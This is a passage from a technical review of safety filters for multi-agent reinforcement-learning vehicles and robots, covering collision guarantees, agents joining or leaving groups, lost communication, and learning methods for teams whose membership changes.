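Every collision under the one-step filters followed a step at which no available action met the condition, as the example of the stationary car suggests. The look-ahead also mattered more than precise geometry. A look-ahead filter that represented the cars as rounded shapes instead of rectangles had no collisions, whereas the one-step filter with exact rectangles had many.

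The theorem already implies the zero collisions in the table, because the simulator moves the cars with the same model and time steps that the filter uses for its predictions. The tests confirm that the software works as proved, but they cannot show how well the filter would work with real tyres, sensors or radio links. They also show that the filter did little to hinder traffic. More cars reached their exits with it than without it, because without it some crashed in the roundabout.

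The computing time is also encouraging for a growing fleet. With 50 vehicles on the roundabout, each vehicle's filter used an average of 8 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. A central filter for the whole group missed this deadline with 20 or more vehicles. Even in dense traffic, the vehicle with the most neighbours within reach had only 9 to 12, because cars in a crowd drive slowly and stop sooner.

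A further test used drone recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at the same roundabout, which covered 115 km in total. A filtered policy replaced every human driver and entered at the recorded time, place and speed. The mixed fleet of 1,213 cars and 51 vans kept its real dimensions, and the vans had weaker brakes. No vehicle collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds.

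The shorter time does not mean that the policies drive better than people by the same rules, because the filter does not encode the right of way. Human drivers typically let a car on the roundabout go first if it was less than 3.89 seconds away, but the policies pulled out in front of cars as close as 1.39 seconds away. In one scene, the car on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. The ride was also rougher, with about four times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Because policies replaced every human driver, no policy met a vehicle without the filter. Xu and colleagues also left out recordings with pedestrians and cyclists.

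### Learning with the filter switched on

A policy that collides on a new map needs more training there, but a fleet on public roads must not collide while it trains. Xu and colleagues therefore continued training their ten unsafe policies with the Backup-Horizon CBF as the filter, once on each policy's old map and once on the new one. None of the 20 runs had a collision. Without a filter, the policies collided an average of 2.29 times per kilometre during the same training.

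A policy can have trouble learning from actions that the filter changes. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem action aliasing. Suppose the hardest acceleration that is still safe is 0.5 m/s². Whether the policy proposes 1, 2 or 3 m/s², the filter changes it to 0.5, and the car ends up in the same place with the same reward. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward that 1 was closer to safe than 3. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues found that this helped in most of their simulated tasks but slightly hurt one algorithm in a navigation task, where the best route passed close to obstacles.

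This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns the final result of learning and not its speed. Filters can also speed up learning, because the agent wastes less time on crashes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated drifting car learned faster with a filter than without one. The filter made large corrections early in training and few later on, although early attempts still ended prematurely because the car strayed too far from its path.

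Xu and colleagues also added a penalty for corrections. The filter changed 13.7 per cent of the policies' actions before the additional training and 6.1 per cent after it. With the filter switched off, the further-trained policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89.

### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy that has always had a filter may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so a policy that followed the path exactly would leave that area.

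With a mild penalty for corrections, the trained policy scored 214.1 out of a possible 250 with the filter on and only 31.2 with it off. It had come to depend on the filter even for flying the figure. With a penalty ten times as heavy, the average score was 210.7 with the filter on or off. The heavier penalty thus made the policy much less dependent on the filter, with only a small loss of performance, though results without the filter still varied much more from flight to flight.

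However, a policy that performs well without the filter can still be unsafe. Every policy in the study broke the limits once the researchers removed the filter, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. The policies of Xu and colleagues also still had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, or one every 25 km. A penalty for corrections is therefore worth having as a second line of defence, but it does not justify removing the filter.

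### A guarantee for the model

The more serious objection is that the filter relies on a model of how the cars move, and real cars may move differently. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allowed for some error in their drone filter by setting a bound on how far the drone's real motion could depart from the prediction. The largest error they measured was 0.0205 in the main simulation and 0.1267 on a real drone, where they used a simpler model. They considered many of the largest errors outliers and set the bound at 0.0515, so the drone sometimes departed from the model by more than the filter allowed for. A wider bound would have covered those cases but made the filter more cautious.

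If wear has reduced the rear car's braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² but the filter still assumes 5, the filter will accept gaps that are too short. The car now needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, so the safe gap to the car ahead is 18.1 m plus the clearance, but the filter still accepts 12.6 m. If both cars have to brake at that distance, they collide, even though the filter's calculations were correct for the original brakes.

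A new vehicle type with stronger brakes can also endanger the cars behind it. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops from 10 m/s in 6.25 m, and an older car following at 15 m/s needs a gap of 16.25 m plus the clearance. The Backup-Horizon CBF handles this correctly if the new vehicle broadcasts its true braking strength. If the vehicle broadcasts the old fleet's figure, or nothing, the car behind will follow too closely.

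## What must hold at the moment a vehicle or robot joins, leaves or stops communicating?

In their proof for the Backup-Horizon CBF, Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles can stop safely after a new one joins. The CBF filter cannot enforce this condition for joining, because it only corrects vehicles that already run it.

### A car pulls out 20 metres ahead

Suppose a parked car outside the group pulls out 20 m in front of a robotaxi that can brake at 5 m/s². If the robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s, it needs 22.5 m to stop, so the car's arrival breaks the condition. At 13 m/s it needs 16.9 m and can stop in time. The highest speed from which it can stop within 20 m is about 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h.

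A vehicle that is already moving when it joins needs less room. If it enters the lane at 10 m/s, a robotaxi behind it at 15 m/s needs only the 12.5 m plus clearance calculated earlier for two moving cars. A 20 m gap is therefore long enough for a car coming off a slip road but too short for one leaving a parking space.

If the condition is broken, the backup manoeuvre no longer reliably prevents a collision. If the robotaxi brakes fully from 15 m/s while the newcomer accelerates away at 3 m/s², the two never get closer than about 6 m. But if the newcomer also runs the filter and performs its own backup manoeuvre, it stays where it is, and the robotaxi hits it at 5 m/s.

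Testing the condition takes little work, because a newcomer does not change how the others would brake. When a ninth robot joins eight, the group only has to check the eight new pairs and whether the newcomer's braking path stays within its lane, without rechecking the 28 pairs among the original eight.

The newcomer also has to divide margins by the same rule as everyone else. In the earlier example, the follower could use 1.2 m of the pair's margin and the leader 0.3 m. A leader from another manufacturer that assumed an equal split would use 0.75 m, bringing the pair's total to 1.95 m instead of 1.5 m. The proof requires the same $\lambda$ in every vehicle, so a mixed fleet would need a common standard for both the shares and $\lambda$.

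### Who checks the newcomer?

In most of the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the simulator checked the condition and placed each new vehicle at a random point on its route where the condition held. In the test with recorded traffic, the group stayed in a safely stoppable state through all 1,264 arrivals. This is encouraging, but those vehicles were driving into a roundabout, which is an easier case than a car leaving a parking space.

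A robotaxi company can run the test for its own vehicles and keep one at the kerb until the gap is long enough, but on an open road it can't make other vehicles wait. Drivers who pull out generally have to give way, but they judge the gap by eye and don't know how hard the robotaxi can brake. The company can only leave room for them in advance. A robotaxi passing a row of parked cars at 13 m/s can cope with one pulling out 17 m ahead, but at 15 m/s it needs almost 23 m.

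The operator of a controlled site, such as a warehouse or container terminal, can hold every newcomer at a gate until it passes the test. The wait is often short. In the example, the robotaxi has driven past the parked car in less than two seconds.

### Asking before joining

Plug-and-play control is a procedure for handling such requests. Control engineers developed it for networks of physically connected systems, such as the regions of a power grid, where each part has its own controller and disturbs its neighbours. Two 2013 papers set out the main ideas: *Plug-and-Play Decentralized Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems*, by Riverso, Farina and Ferrari-Trecate, and *Plug and Play Distributed Model Predictive Control Based on Distributed Invariance and Optimization*, by Zeilinger, Pu and colleagues.

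A new part first sends a request to join, with a description of itself and its connections. The parts it would affect then redesign their controllers, while the rest of the network keeps its old ones. Each redesign includes a feasibility test, which checks whether any controller can keep the part within its limits despite disturbances from its neighbours. If any test fails, the network rejects the request.

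An example shows why refusal is necessary. Suppose a part may stray at most 10 units from its set point and each neighbour can push it by up to 3. Three neighbours can push it 9 units, which leaves 1 for its own errors. A fourth could bring the total to 12, over the limit however well the part's controller works, so the network has to turn the fourth neighbour away or weaken the connection.

Even after the test is passed, the network may be in a state that the old controllers can handle and the new ones cannot. Zeilinger and colleagues therefore add a transition phase before the switch, in which the old controllers steer the network to a state that the new ones can handle too. The newcomer connects only then. Departures follow the same procedure, because removing a part also changes the disturbances its neighbours must expect.

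These guarantees do not transfer directly to vehicles. The theory covers linear systems with known models, whose connections stay fixed between requests, whereas a car's neighbours change every few seconds. Also, if the local redesign means retraining a policy, nobody can predict how long that will take or whether the result will be safe.

A safety filter reduces this difficulty because its guarantee does not depend on the policies. With the Backup-Horizon CBF, the redesign could consist of entering the newcomer's size, braking strength and route in its neighbours' filters. The pair checks would serve as the feasibility test, and the neighbours could slow down in a transition phase until all the checks pass. The policies could then adapt to the newcomer while the filter stays on.

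### One learned function for any number of neighbours

The braking calculation works for vehicles with a simple model and a predictable way to stop. For other systems, or in unknown surroundings, researchers have tried to learn the barrier function from data. The best-known example, GCBF+ (*IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2025), treats the group as a graph that links any two agents within sensing range of each other. It trains a single function $h$ that every agent applies to its own surroundings.

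Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, use GCBF+ as a controller and summarise its central condition:

$$\dot h(\bar{x}_{\mathcal{N}_i})\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(\bar{x}_{\mathcal{N}_i})\big)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\mathcal{N}_i}$ stands for the states of agent $i$ and its neighbours, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and grows with its argument. The condition is the continuous-time form of the barrier condition in the previous section, with one margin per neighbourhood instead of one per pair.

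Because $h$ depends only on a neighbourhood, the size of the whole group does not appear in the condition. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) shows that, for a swarm of any size, if $h$ is a valid barrier function, the policy satisfies the condition, and every agent's margin is non-negative at the start, then all the margins stay non-negative.

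The guarantee holds for any fixed number of agents, so it does not automatically carry over when a ninth robot joins eight others. It applies again only if all nine margins are non-negative after the ninth joins. The version in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) requires that neighbours at the edge of sensing range have no influence on $h$, so the margin does not jump when a robot approaches from a distance and crosses that edge. But if a worker switches on a robot in the middle of the floor, already within a neighbour's sensing range, that neighbour's margin can drop instantly from positive to negative.

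The larger gap is the assumption that $h$ is valid. Training lowers a penalty for violating the condition in situations that the simulated robots encountered, but the condition may not hold in others, which is why Bousias and colleagues call the learned function a candidate. Such methods also tend to assume that all agents have the same dynamics, and they reduce communication by relying on every agent following the same policy. The theorem therefore does not cover a new type of vehicle with its own software.

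The evidence for large groups comes from simulation. Xu and colleagues write that learned graph barriers scale to more than a thousand agents, but that nobody has verified the barriers. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and report that it carries over to hundreds or thousands. Their hardware test used eight small drones, which swapped places among fixed and moving obstacles.

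Dense groups cause the most problems. Wang and colleagues criticise GCBF+ because its guarantee covers only one step ahead, so agents can get too close and then block each other or collide. Eappen and colleagues left obstacles out of their scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to cause deadlocks around them. They also report that an earlier planner with barrier-function filtering sent agents along similar routes, causing deadlocks and collisions.

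### Three aircraft in a leaky corner

A newcomer can pass every pairwise safety test and still make the group unsafe. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated air taxis in winged flight. These aircraft must fly at 30 m/s or more, so they cannot stop in the air. At their usual speed of 57 m/s, their tightest turn has a radius of about 570 m.

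The researchers computed the exact set of positions, headings and speeds from which two aircraft can avoid each other. Aircraft 1 and 2 started near the edge of this set, and their filters kept them apart. When the researchers added a third aircraft, all three pairs were within their safe sets, but the aircraft came closer than the required distance even though all of them tried to avoid it. The manoeuvre that would get aircraft 1 clear of one neighbour conflicted with the one it needed to avoid the other.

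Researchers call such a state a leaky corner. A pairwise test checks whether some manoeuvre would save each pair, but not whether the same manoeuvre by aircraft 1 would save both pairs. The Backup-Horizon CBF avoids this problem because braking satisfies all of a vehicle's constraints at once. Aircraft that cannot stop have no equally simple choice.

Computing the safe set for all three aircraft together would close the gap, but it would take too much computation. Five numbers describe the relative state of two of these aircraft, and computing their safe set took up to an hour on a graphics processor. Three aircraft need nine numbers. With 50 grid points per number, the grid for three aircraft has $50^4$, or 6.25 million, times as many points as the grid for two.

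Choi and colleagues instead look for states where conflicts cannot arise. They define $V(s^{ij})$ as the smallest distance that aircraft $i$ and $j$ will reach if both do their best to stay apart. For $V_{\text{worst}}(s^{ij})$, only one of them tries and the other does the worst it can. With $r$ as the required distance, aircraft $i$ has no conflict if

$$V(s^{ij})\ge r\ \text{ for every neighbour } j,\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{worst}}(s^{ij})<r\ \text{ for at most one of them.}$$

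Aircraft $i$ then needs to coordinate with at most one neighbour, because each of the others is far enough away to keep clear of $i$ whatever $i$ does. This could serve as a condition for joining. It protects aircraft $i$ from contradictory demands, but its neighbours may still get in each other's way. Choi and colleagues describe preventing this as an open problem, and their formal guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

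Their practical method has three layers:

- A learned policy tries to avoid having more than one other aircraft within a "conflict range". Training penalises the policy only when at least two others are in this range, and more heavily the faster they approach.
- If several neighbours come close anyway, a selection rule picks the one with the smallest safety margin.
- A filter corrects the action with respect to that neighbour.

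The conflict range is the distance beyond which a neighbour can do no harm, even if it behaves in the worst possible way. When the required distance is 2,200 feet (about 670 m), the conflict range is 4,600 feet (1.4 km). Training starts without the filter, which is switched on halfway through, and the required distance increases from zero to its final value. Without these measures, the policy might learn to stay away from all its neighbours and never reach its destination.

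In drone simulations, all three methods did well with four drones, the number used in training. With eight, the drones were never too close together under the layered method, but they were in about 9 per cent of the recorded data under each of the other two. Three real drones using the layered method finished a course through shared waypoints in 13 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to come round again.

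The air taxis were a harder test. The researchers trained with four aircraft, then tested with eight merging into one corridor towards San Francisco and with 16 flying along two crossing corridors. Aircraft set off at staggered times, so traffic built up during the run.

| Training | Merging: mean travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: mean travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
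| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios, but at the crossing it was hardly safer than training without any safety measures, and it did not eliminate close encounters in either scenario. Aircraft that learn to avoid crowds enter fewer leaky corners, but this does not replace a rule that keeps the next aircraft on the ground until there is room for it.

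### Leaving the group and leaving the road

A planned exit is the easiest change to handle, because the constraints involving a vehicle disappear when it drives off the site and the remaining ones still hold. The Backup-Horizon CBF also covers a convoy that loses its middle truck, because the filter was already checking the first truck against the third if they were within reach of each other.

A vehicle can also leave the group while staying on the road, for instance when a human driver takes over and the vehicle stops sharing its data. Neighbouring vehicles can then no longer coordinate with it, but they still have to avoid it without knowing where it will go next.

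The danger of a breakdown depends on whether the vehicle can still carry out its backup manoeuvre. If its planning software crashes but its brakes and steering work, it can stop along its route as predicted. If it instead stops instantly, for example because it has hit something, the prediction fails, and a car following at 15 m/s with the minimum gap of 12.5 m plus the clearance would hit it at about 10 m/s. A car that loses its brakes similarly endangers the vehicles in front of it.

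The proof assumes a perfect radio link, but a vehicle that misses an expected message can keep the guarantee by braking for one step. Braking satisfies the vehicle's constraints whatever its neighbours do, provided they satisfy their own. If a neighbour also misses a message, it brakes too.

But this rule would make a vehicle brake too often. Suppose it has ten neighbours and one message in 100 goes missing. In any step, the chance that at least one of the ten messages is missing is about 9.6 per cent. At ten steps per second, the vehicle would brake hard for a tenth of a second about once a second. The rule also does nothing about a vehicle whose radio never worked, because nobody expects a message from it.

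A vehicle could instead assume the worst about a silent neighbour. Choi and colleagues describe a filter that keeps two aircraft apart even if one makes the most dangerous moves it can. This filter needs more space, and the aircraft must have that space before they lose contact. Two air taxis 3,000 feet apart may be safe only because both will turn away. If one stops cooperating, it may be too late for the other to switch to the stricter filter.

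### When the whole fleet stops

If the network fails for every vehicle, they all brake at once. This is safe in the theory because the filter has been predicting it at every step, and a stationary fleet counts as safe in the proof for as long as it remains stationary.

Vehicles that stop when they lose communication can block streets. On 28 June 2022, nearly 60 driverless cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped working in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (*Wired*, 2022), which drew on internal messages, reported that as many as 20 of the cars caused a jam and some stood on pedestrian crossings.

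The cars had not hit each other, so a collision count would have missed the problem. A stopped car can still block an ambulance or force other drivers into the opposite lane. A fleet therefore needs backup manoeuvres that end in a suitable place, and these are harder to guarantee than a stop in the lane. Pulling over may require a lane change, and if 20 cars head for the same stretch of kerb, their manoeuvres are no longer independent, as the simple pair checks require.

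### Robots whose radio links come and go

Another way to prepare for lost contact is to base safety on what each robot can measure itself. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, do this for wheeled robots that can exchange data only within a certain distance, so the links between them change as they move. The learned policy uses whatever data arrives from neighbours, while the safety filter uses readings from the robot's own laser scanner.

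The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object along 36 beams that cover the half-circle in front of the robot. For each action the policy proposes, the filter predicts where the robot will be a short time later and draws a safety disc around that position. If the disc does not fit within the measured free space, the filter looks for the closest action whose disc does, trying other turning rates at the same speed or at 80 per cent of it.

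This filter can still detect other robots after a radio link is lost, including robots that have never sent a message. But its guarantee is weaker than the Backup-Horizon CBF's. The filter checks one predicted position against the current scan, so it does not account for other robots moving in the meantime, and it does not guarantee that a safe action will exist at the next step.

In simulation, the robots using the filter never collided in 100 runs with each group size from five to eight. Zero collisions in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent per run. Without the filter, collisions ended between 31 and 45 per cent of runs in a related test. All the robots reached their goals in time in 88 per cent of runs with five robots and 68 per cent with eight.

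The delays were caused by robots that had finished their tasks and so left the team's work, but still took up floor space. They stopped at their goals and became obstacles for the robots behind them. The filter rightly kept the later robots out of the crowded area until their time ran out.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the system on four real TurtleBot3 robots in an indoor arena. The robots passed through a narrow corridor, crossed paths at close range and reached their goals without touching. They started from known positions. The links between them could change, but the same four robots took part throughout.

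## How can a policy learn to work in a team whose members change?

When a ninth robot joins a team of eight, a safety filter can stop it from hitting the others, but the robots still have to share the work. Xiao and colleagues' robots avoided collisions but sometimes ran out of time. Other researchers are looking for policies that stay useful when teammates and jobs change.

### A decision problem with a changing team

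The usual model for a cooperating team without a central controller is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions based on what it has seen and done so far. All agents receive the same reward. In 2017 Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib extended this model to teams whose members change within an episode. Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, describe the resulting open Dec-POMDP with nine components. Five of them do the same jobs as in a closed team: the states, the actions, the observations, the shared reward and the length of an episode. The other four handle membership:

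- $\mathcal{N}$ is the population, which contains every agent that could ever take part.
- $\mathcal{I}$ lists the coalitions, or groups of agents that may work together. The team at step $t$ is one of these groups, $I^t$, and only its members act and observe.
- $\phi(s',\mathbf{o}',I'\mid \mathbf{a},s,I)$ gives the probability of the next state, the next observations and the next team, given the present state, team and joint action.
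- $b_0$ gives the odds of each starting state and starting team.

In the factory, $\mathcal{N}$ would contain nine robots, and the team would change from $\{1,\dots,8\}$ to $\{1,\dots,9\}$ when the new robot starts work. *TANDEM* adds changing tasks to the model. The state includes a list of current tasks, and an agent can choose to work only on tasks in that list.

The model does this by making turnover part of its rules. Because $\phi$ is the same at every step, robots join and leave with fixed probabilities, and a policy can learn to account for this turnover. The model suits robots that regularly leave to charge. But a tenth robot that the factory buys next year is not in $\mathcal{N}$, so the model does not cover its arrival, just as the closed model did not cover the ninth robot's.

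### Whose action earned the reward?

When a team shares one reward, the learning algorithm has to estimate how much each agent contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder when members change. Suppose robot 5 clears a blocked aisle and then leaves to charge. A minute later, robot 3 drives through the aisle and delivers a part. The reward arrives after robot 5 has left, so the algorithm may give robot 5 no credit for clearing the aisle.

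Arrivals can cause the opposite error. If a ninth robot raises the team's deliveries from 40 to 45 an hour, the shared reward rises. Unless the algorithm accounts for the new robot, it may reinforce whatever the other eight were doing at the time.

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated wildfire. Firefighters stand at fixed places on a grid, and at each step they either fight a fire within reach or do nothing. They leave the team when they run out of suppressant and rejoin after refilling. Fires can start, spread and burn out.

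Saleh Abadi and Soh tested two standard algorithms on a three-by-three firefighting grid: a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action, and multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which MAPPO-Lagrangian extends with a cost limit. They trained both for 160,000 episodes, then tested them in 250 runs. Both earned the most reward when nothing changed. They earned less when firefighters dropped out, new fires appeared or equipment wore down, and least when all of these happened together. Training also took about 1.2 times as long to settle.

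Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the drop in reward to incorrect credit assignment because the training errors also became noisier. However, they did not measure credit assignment directly, and a team with absent members and additional fires would earn less reward even if credit were assigned correctly.

Both algorithms also needed inputs of a fixed size, so the researchers used placeholders for absent agents and tasks. This workaround requires setting a maximum team size in advance.

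### Pointing at a task

Like the graph networks described earlier, a pointer network needs no such maximum, because it can choose an item from a list of any length. Saleh Abadi and colleagues use one in PLATO.

PLATO's actor first computes the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each property of the agents, such as their remaining suppressant. These statistics take up the same space for three agents as for thirty. The actor turns them into a vector $q$, called the query, and turns the description of each task $x$ into a vector $k_x$, called a key. It then gives each task a score:

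$$u_x=\mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(W_K k_x+W_q q).$$

Training sets the vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_q$. The actor converts the scores into probabilities and picks a task or the option of doing nothing. When a new fire starts, the list gets one more key, but the network stays the same.

The team summary loses information, though, because the actor computes the statistics separately for each property. A full firefighter near the fire and an empty one far away produce the same summary as an empty one near the fire and a full one far away.

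PLATO was tested against three other learned methods and several fixed rules, such as always fighting the strongest or the weakest fire. DICG and DGN are graph-based methods for team coordination, and MOHITO is for tasks that change. The table gives the average reward per episode in the four hardest settings. Refilling was less reliable when fires could also spread.

| Method | 3×3 grid, random new fires | 3×3 grid, new and spreading fires | 4×4 grid, random new fires | 4×4 grid, new and spreading fires |
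|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 112.8 | 80.5 | 228.8 | 149.4 |
| DICG | 59.8 | 40.8 | 128.6 | 74.4 |
| DGN | 44.6 | 31.6 | 83.0 | 64.2 |
| MOHITO | 42.4 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 33.9 |
| Best fixed rule | 70.4 | 37.4 | 161.2 | 80.6 |

PLATO clearly performed best in all four settings. However, the other learned methods were weak baselines, since a fixed rule beat all of them in three of the four.

MOHITO had done better in its original setting. Anil (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Open Systems*, developed it for simulated ridesharing, where new passengers keep appearing but the vehicles stay the same. It earned 29.78 per cent more on average than two fixed rules, partly by pooling passengers going the same way. It was only slightly better than another learning method, and some agents never learned a good policy.

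PLATO was less reliable on grids it had not trained on. After training on a two-by-three grid, it scored only 5.0 on the three-by-three grid with new and spreading fires, while DGN scored 27.2. A version with memory of earlier steps scored 18.5. These tests changed the map and the fires but kept the same team, so they do not show how well PLATO would work with more firefighters than it trained with. PLATO also assumes that each agent can observe all the agents and tasks, which a robot in a large factory cannot do.

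### Training on what each robot can see

In centralised training, the critic uses data from the whole factory, but each robot later has to act on its own sensors. Suppose robot 3 waits at a corner while robot 9 approaches out of sight. Based on robot 3's sensor data alone, waiting looks like wasted time, but the critic also has robot 9's position and can account for the blockage that waiting prevented.

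TANDEM evaluates each action twice with the same critic. The first evaluation uses the full state and gives a central advantage $\hat A^G$, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. For the second, it hides everything the agent cannot observe, which gives a local advantage $\hat A^W$. It then mixes the two:

$$\hat A=\chi\,\hat A^G+(1-\chi)\,\hat A^W,\qquad \chi=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,-\hat A^G\hat A^W)}{\text{MAD}}\right).$$

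MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely the product of the two advantages varies across the training data. The full formula adds a tiny constant to MAD to avoid dividing by zero. If the advantages have the same sign, $\chi$ is zero and the agent learns only from the local advantage. If they have opposite signs, $\chi$ rises towards 1 and the central advantage gets more weight.

If robot 3's wait has a central advantage of 2 and a local advantage of −1, and MAD is 2, then $\chi$ is about 0.76 and the mixed advantage is about 1.3. Training therefore makes robot 3 more likely to wait. It still cannot see round the corner, so it can only learn to wait there more often, whether or not another robot is coming.

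The critic uses an attention network, which computes a weight for each item in a list and so accepts any number of agents and tasks. Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared TANDEM with six established algorithms in nine settings, and TANDEM had the best average in eight. In the wildfire setting with a changing team, it scored 290.1, against 284.5 for the next-best algorithm and 251.5 for MAPPO. When fires started and spread faster, MAPPO scored 315.3 and TANDEM 306.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

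The mixing rule explains only part of these results. Without it, the score in the first wildfire setting fell from 290.1 to 272.6, which is still above MAPPO's. In a closed version of the wildfire, the two evaluations always agreed, so the rule had no effect, but TANDEM still beat MAPPO by 48.0 to 42.4. The critic's architecture may explain some of the rest. The researchers also trained each method with only one random seed, so their significance tests on 100 new episodes don't measure whether the ranking would hold if the methods were retrained.

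PLATO and TANDEM both leave out changes in capability. Neither was tested with anything like a robot whose brakes wear down while it works.

### Teammates that nobody trained

So far, one learning process has trained the whole team. A ninth robot from another manufacturer would bring a policy that the factory can neither inspect nor change. Researchers call this problem n-agent ad hoc teamwork. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, state its objective as

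$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(\mathcal{M})}\sim X(\mathcal{U},\,\mathcal{C}(\theta))}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R_t\Big].$$

At the start of each episode, the sampling procedure $X$ draws a team $\mathcal{M}$ from a pool of uncontrolled agents $\mathcal{U}$ and a pool of controlled agents $\mathcal{C}$. Training adjusts only the parameters $\theta$ of the controlled agents. The number of uncontrolled agents varies between episodes, but no agent joins or leaves during an episode. All agents are assumed to work for the team's reward $R_t$, which may be true of robots in one factory but not of cars from rival companies.

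One approach is to model unfamiliar teammates. Graph-based Policy Learning, an earlier method, infers each teammate's type and uses a graph network to handle teams of different sizes. *PLATO* points out that this method trains only one agent and assumes that the others keep fixed policies.

Wang and colleagues start from credit assignment instead, dividing the team's value into the contributions of all possible groups of agents. Eight of the factory's own robots and one outside agent can form 511 such groups. A method designed for a fully controlled team covers only the 255 groups without the outside agent and omits the other 256.

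To share the value among the agents, they use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It follows from a few axioms. Efficiency requires the individual shares to add up to the team's value, and symmetry gives equal shares to agents that contribute equally. Under linearity, an agent's share of a sum of games is the sum of its shares in each. Efficiency leads to this formula for agent $i$'s part of the reward:

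$$\phi_i(R_t)=R_t-\sum_{j\ne i}\big(V_j(s_t)-\gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $V_j$ is the estimated value of agent $j$'s share from a given state onwards. The term in brackets is the reward that agent $j$'s estimates imply for this step. If a team of three earns 10 and the estimates for the other two imply 3 and 4, agent $i$ receives 3.

The experiments used a predator-prey game and battles from the video game StarCraft, with teammates trained by five different algorithms. The researchers tested the Shapley method and a variant that drops the efficiency axiom and gives every agent the full team reward. For each base algorithm, at least one of the two methods gave the best results.

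Which variant worked better depended on how unfamiliar the teammates were. When they came from a familiar algorithm but a different training run, the version of the Shapley method that also modelled its teammates beat its rivals in every scenario except the largest. When the algorithm itself was new, the variant without efficiency (the requirement that the agents' shares add up to the team's total reward) did about as well or better in most scenarios. A robot from another manufacturer is more like the second case. Requiring efficiency may then do harm, because the division relies on value estimates that may be wrong for an unfamiliar teammate.

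### The cost of a newcomer's wrong estimates

A team's loss from such errors is easier to calculate in a simpler problem called a bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes the reward. Suppose a learner chooses one of several traffic plans for a warehouse every hour, and each robot works better under some plans than others. When robots join or leave, the best plan for the team can change.

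Mengfan Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, measures the loss as regret, the reward the team misses by not always choosing the best plan for its current members. Each newcomer $m$ arrives with an estimate of its own reward under each plan, and $P_m$ is a known limit on how wrong these estimates can be. The total regret then has an upper bound with two parts. One covers what the team still has to learn after the robots arrive. The other is

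$$2\sum_{m\ \text{arriving}}P_m.$$

If each robot's hourly reward is between 0 and 1, and 100 robots arrive over time with errors of up to 0.1, this part is 20. Better algorithms cannot remove it. Xu constructs cases where any algorithm that chooses one plan for the whole team loses at least a quarter of this amount on average, or 5 in this example. In these cases, the newcomers stay for only one round, so the team must act on their estimates before it can check them.

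However, regret stops growing if one plan stays clearly the best and the uncertainty becomes small enough that the algorithm chooses that plan every time. This is more likely in a large fleet, where one newcomer changes the total very little. A robotaxi joining 4,000 others is less likely to change the best plan than a ninth robot joining eight. The theory assumes perfect communication and does not model vehicle movement.

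### Teams that choose their own size

In the work described so far, newcomers arrive from outside. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents create new agents. A dispatcher that sends out more robotaxis when demand rises does something similar. The idea of fluid agents also includes removing agents, but the paper leaves modelling and testing removal to future work.

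The model by Sharma and colleagues adds a "spawn" action and a function that lists the agents alive in each state, up to a fixed maximum. They prove that such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

The way the reward depends on team size strongly affects how large the team grows. In a predator-prey game, two agents had to cooperate to catch each prey, and agents could create others, growing the team from two to as many as ten. In one version, the agents shared a reward of 5 for each catch, so a catch was worth 2.5 to each agent in a team of two but only 0.5 in a team of ten. Agents trained with algorithms that maximised each agent's own reward avoided creating others. With VDN, which maximises the team's total reward, the team settled at about six agents.

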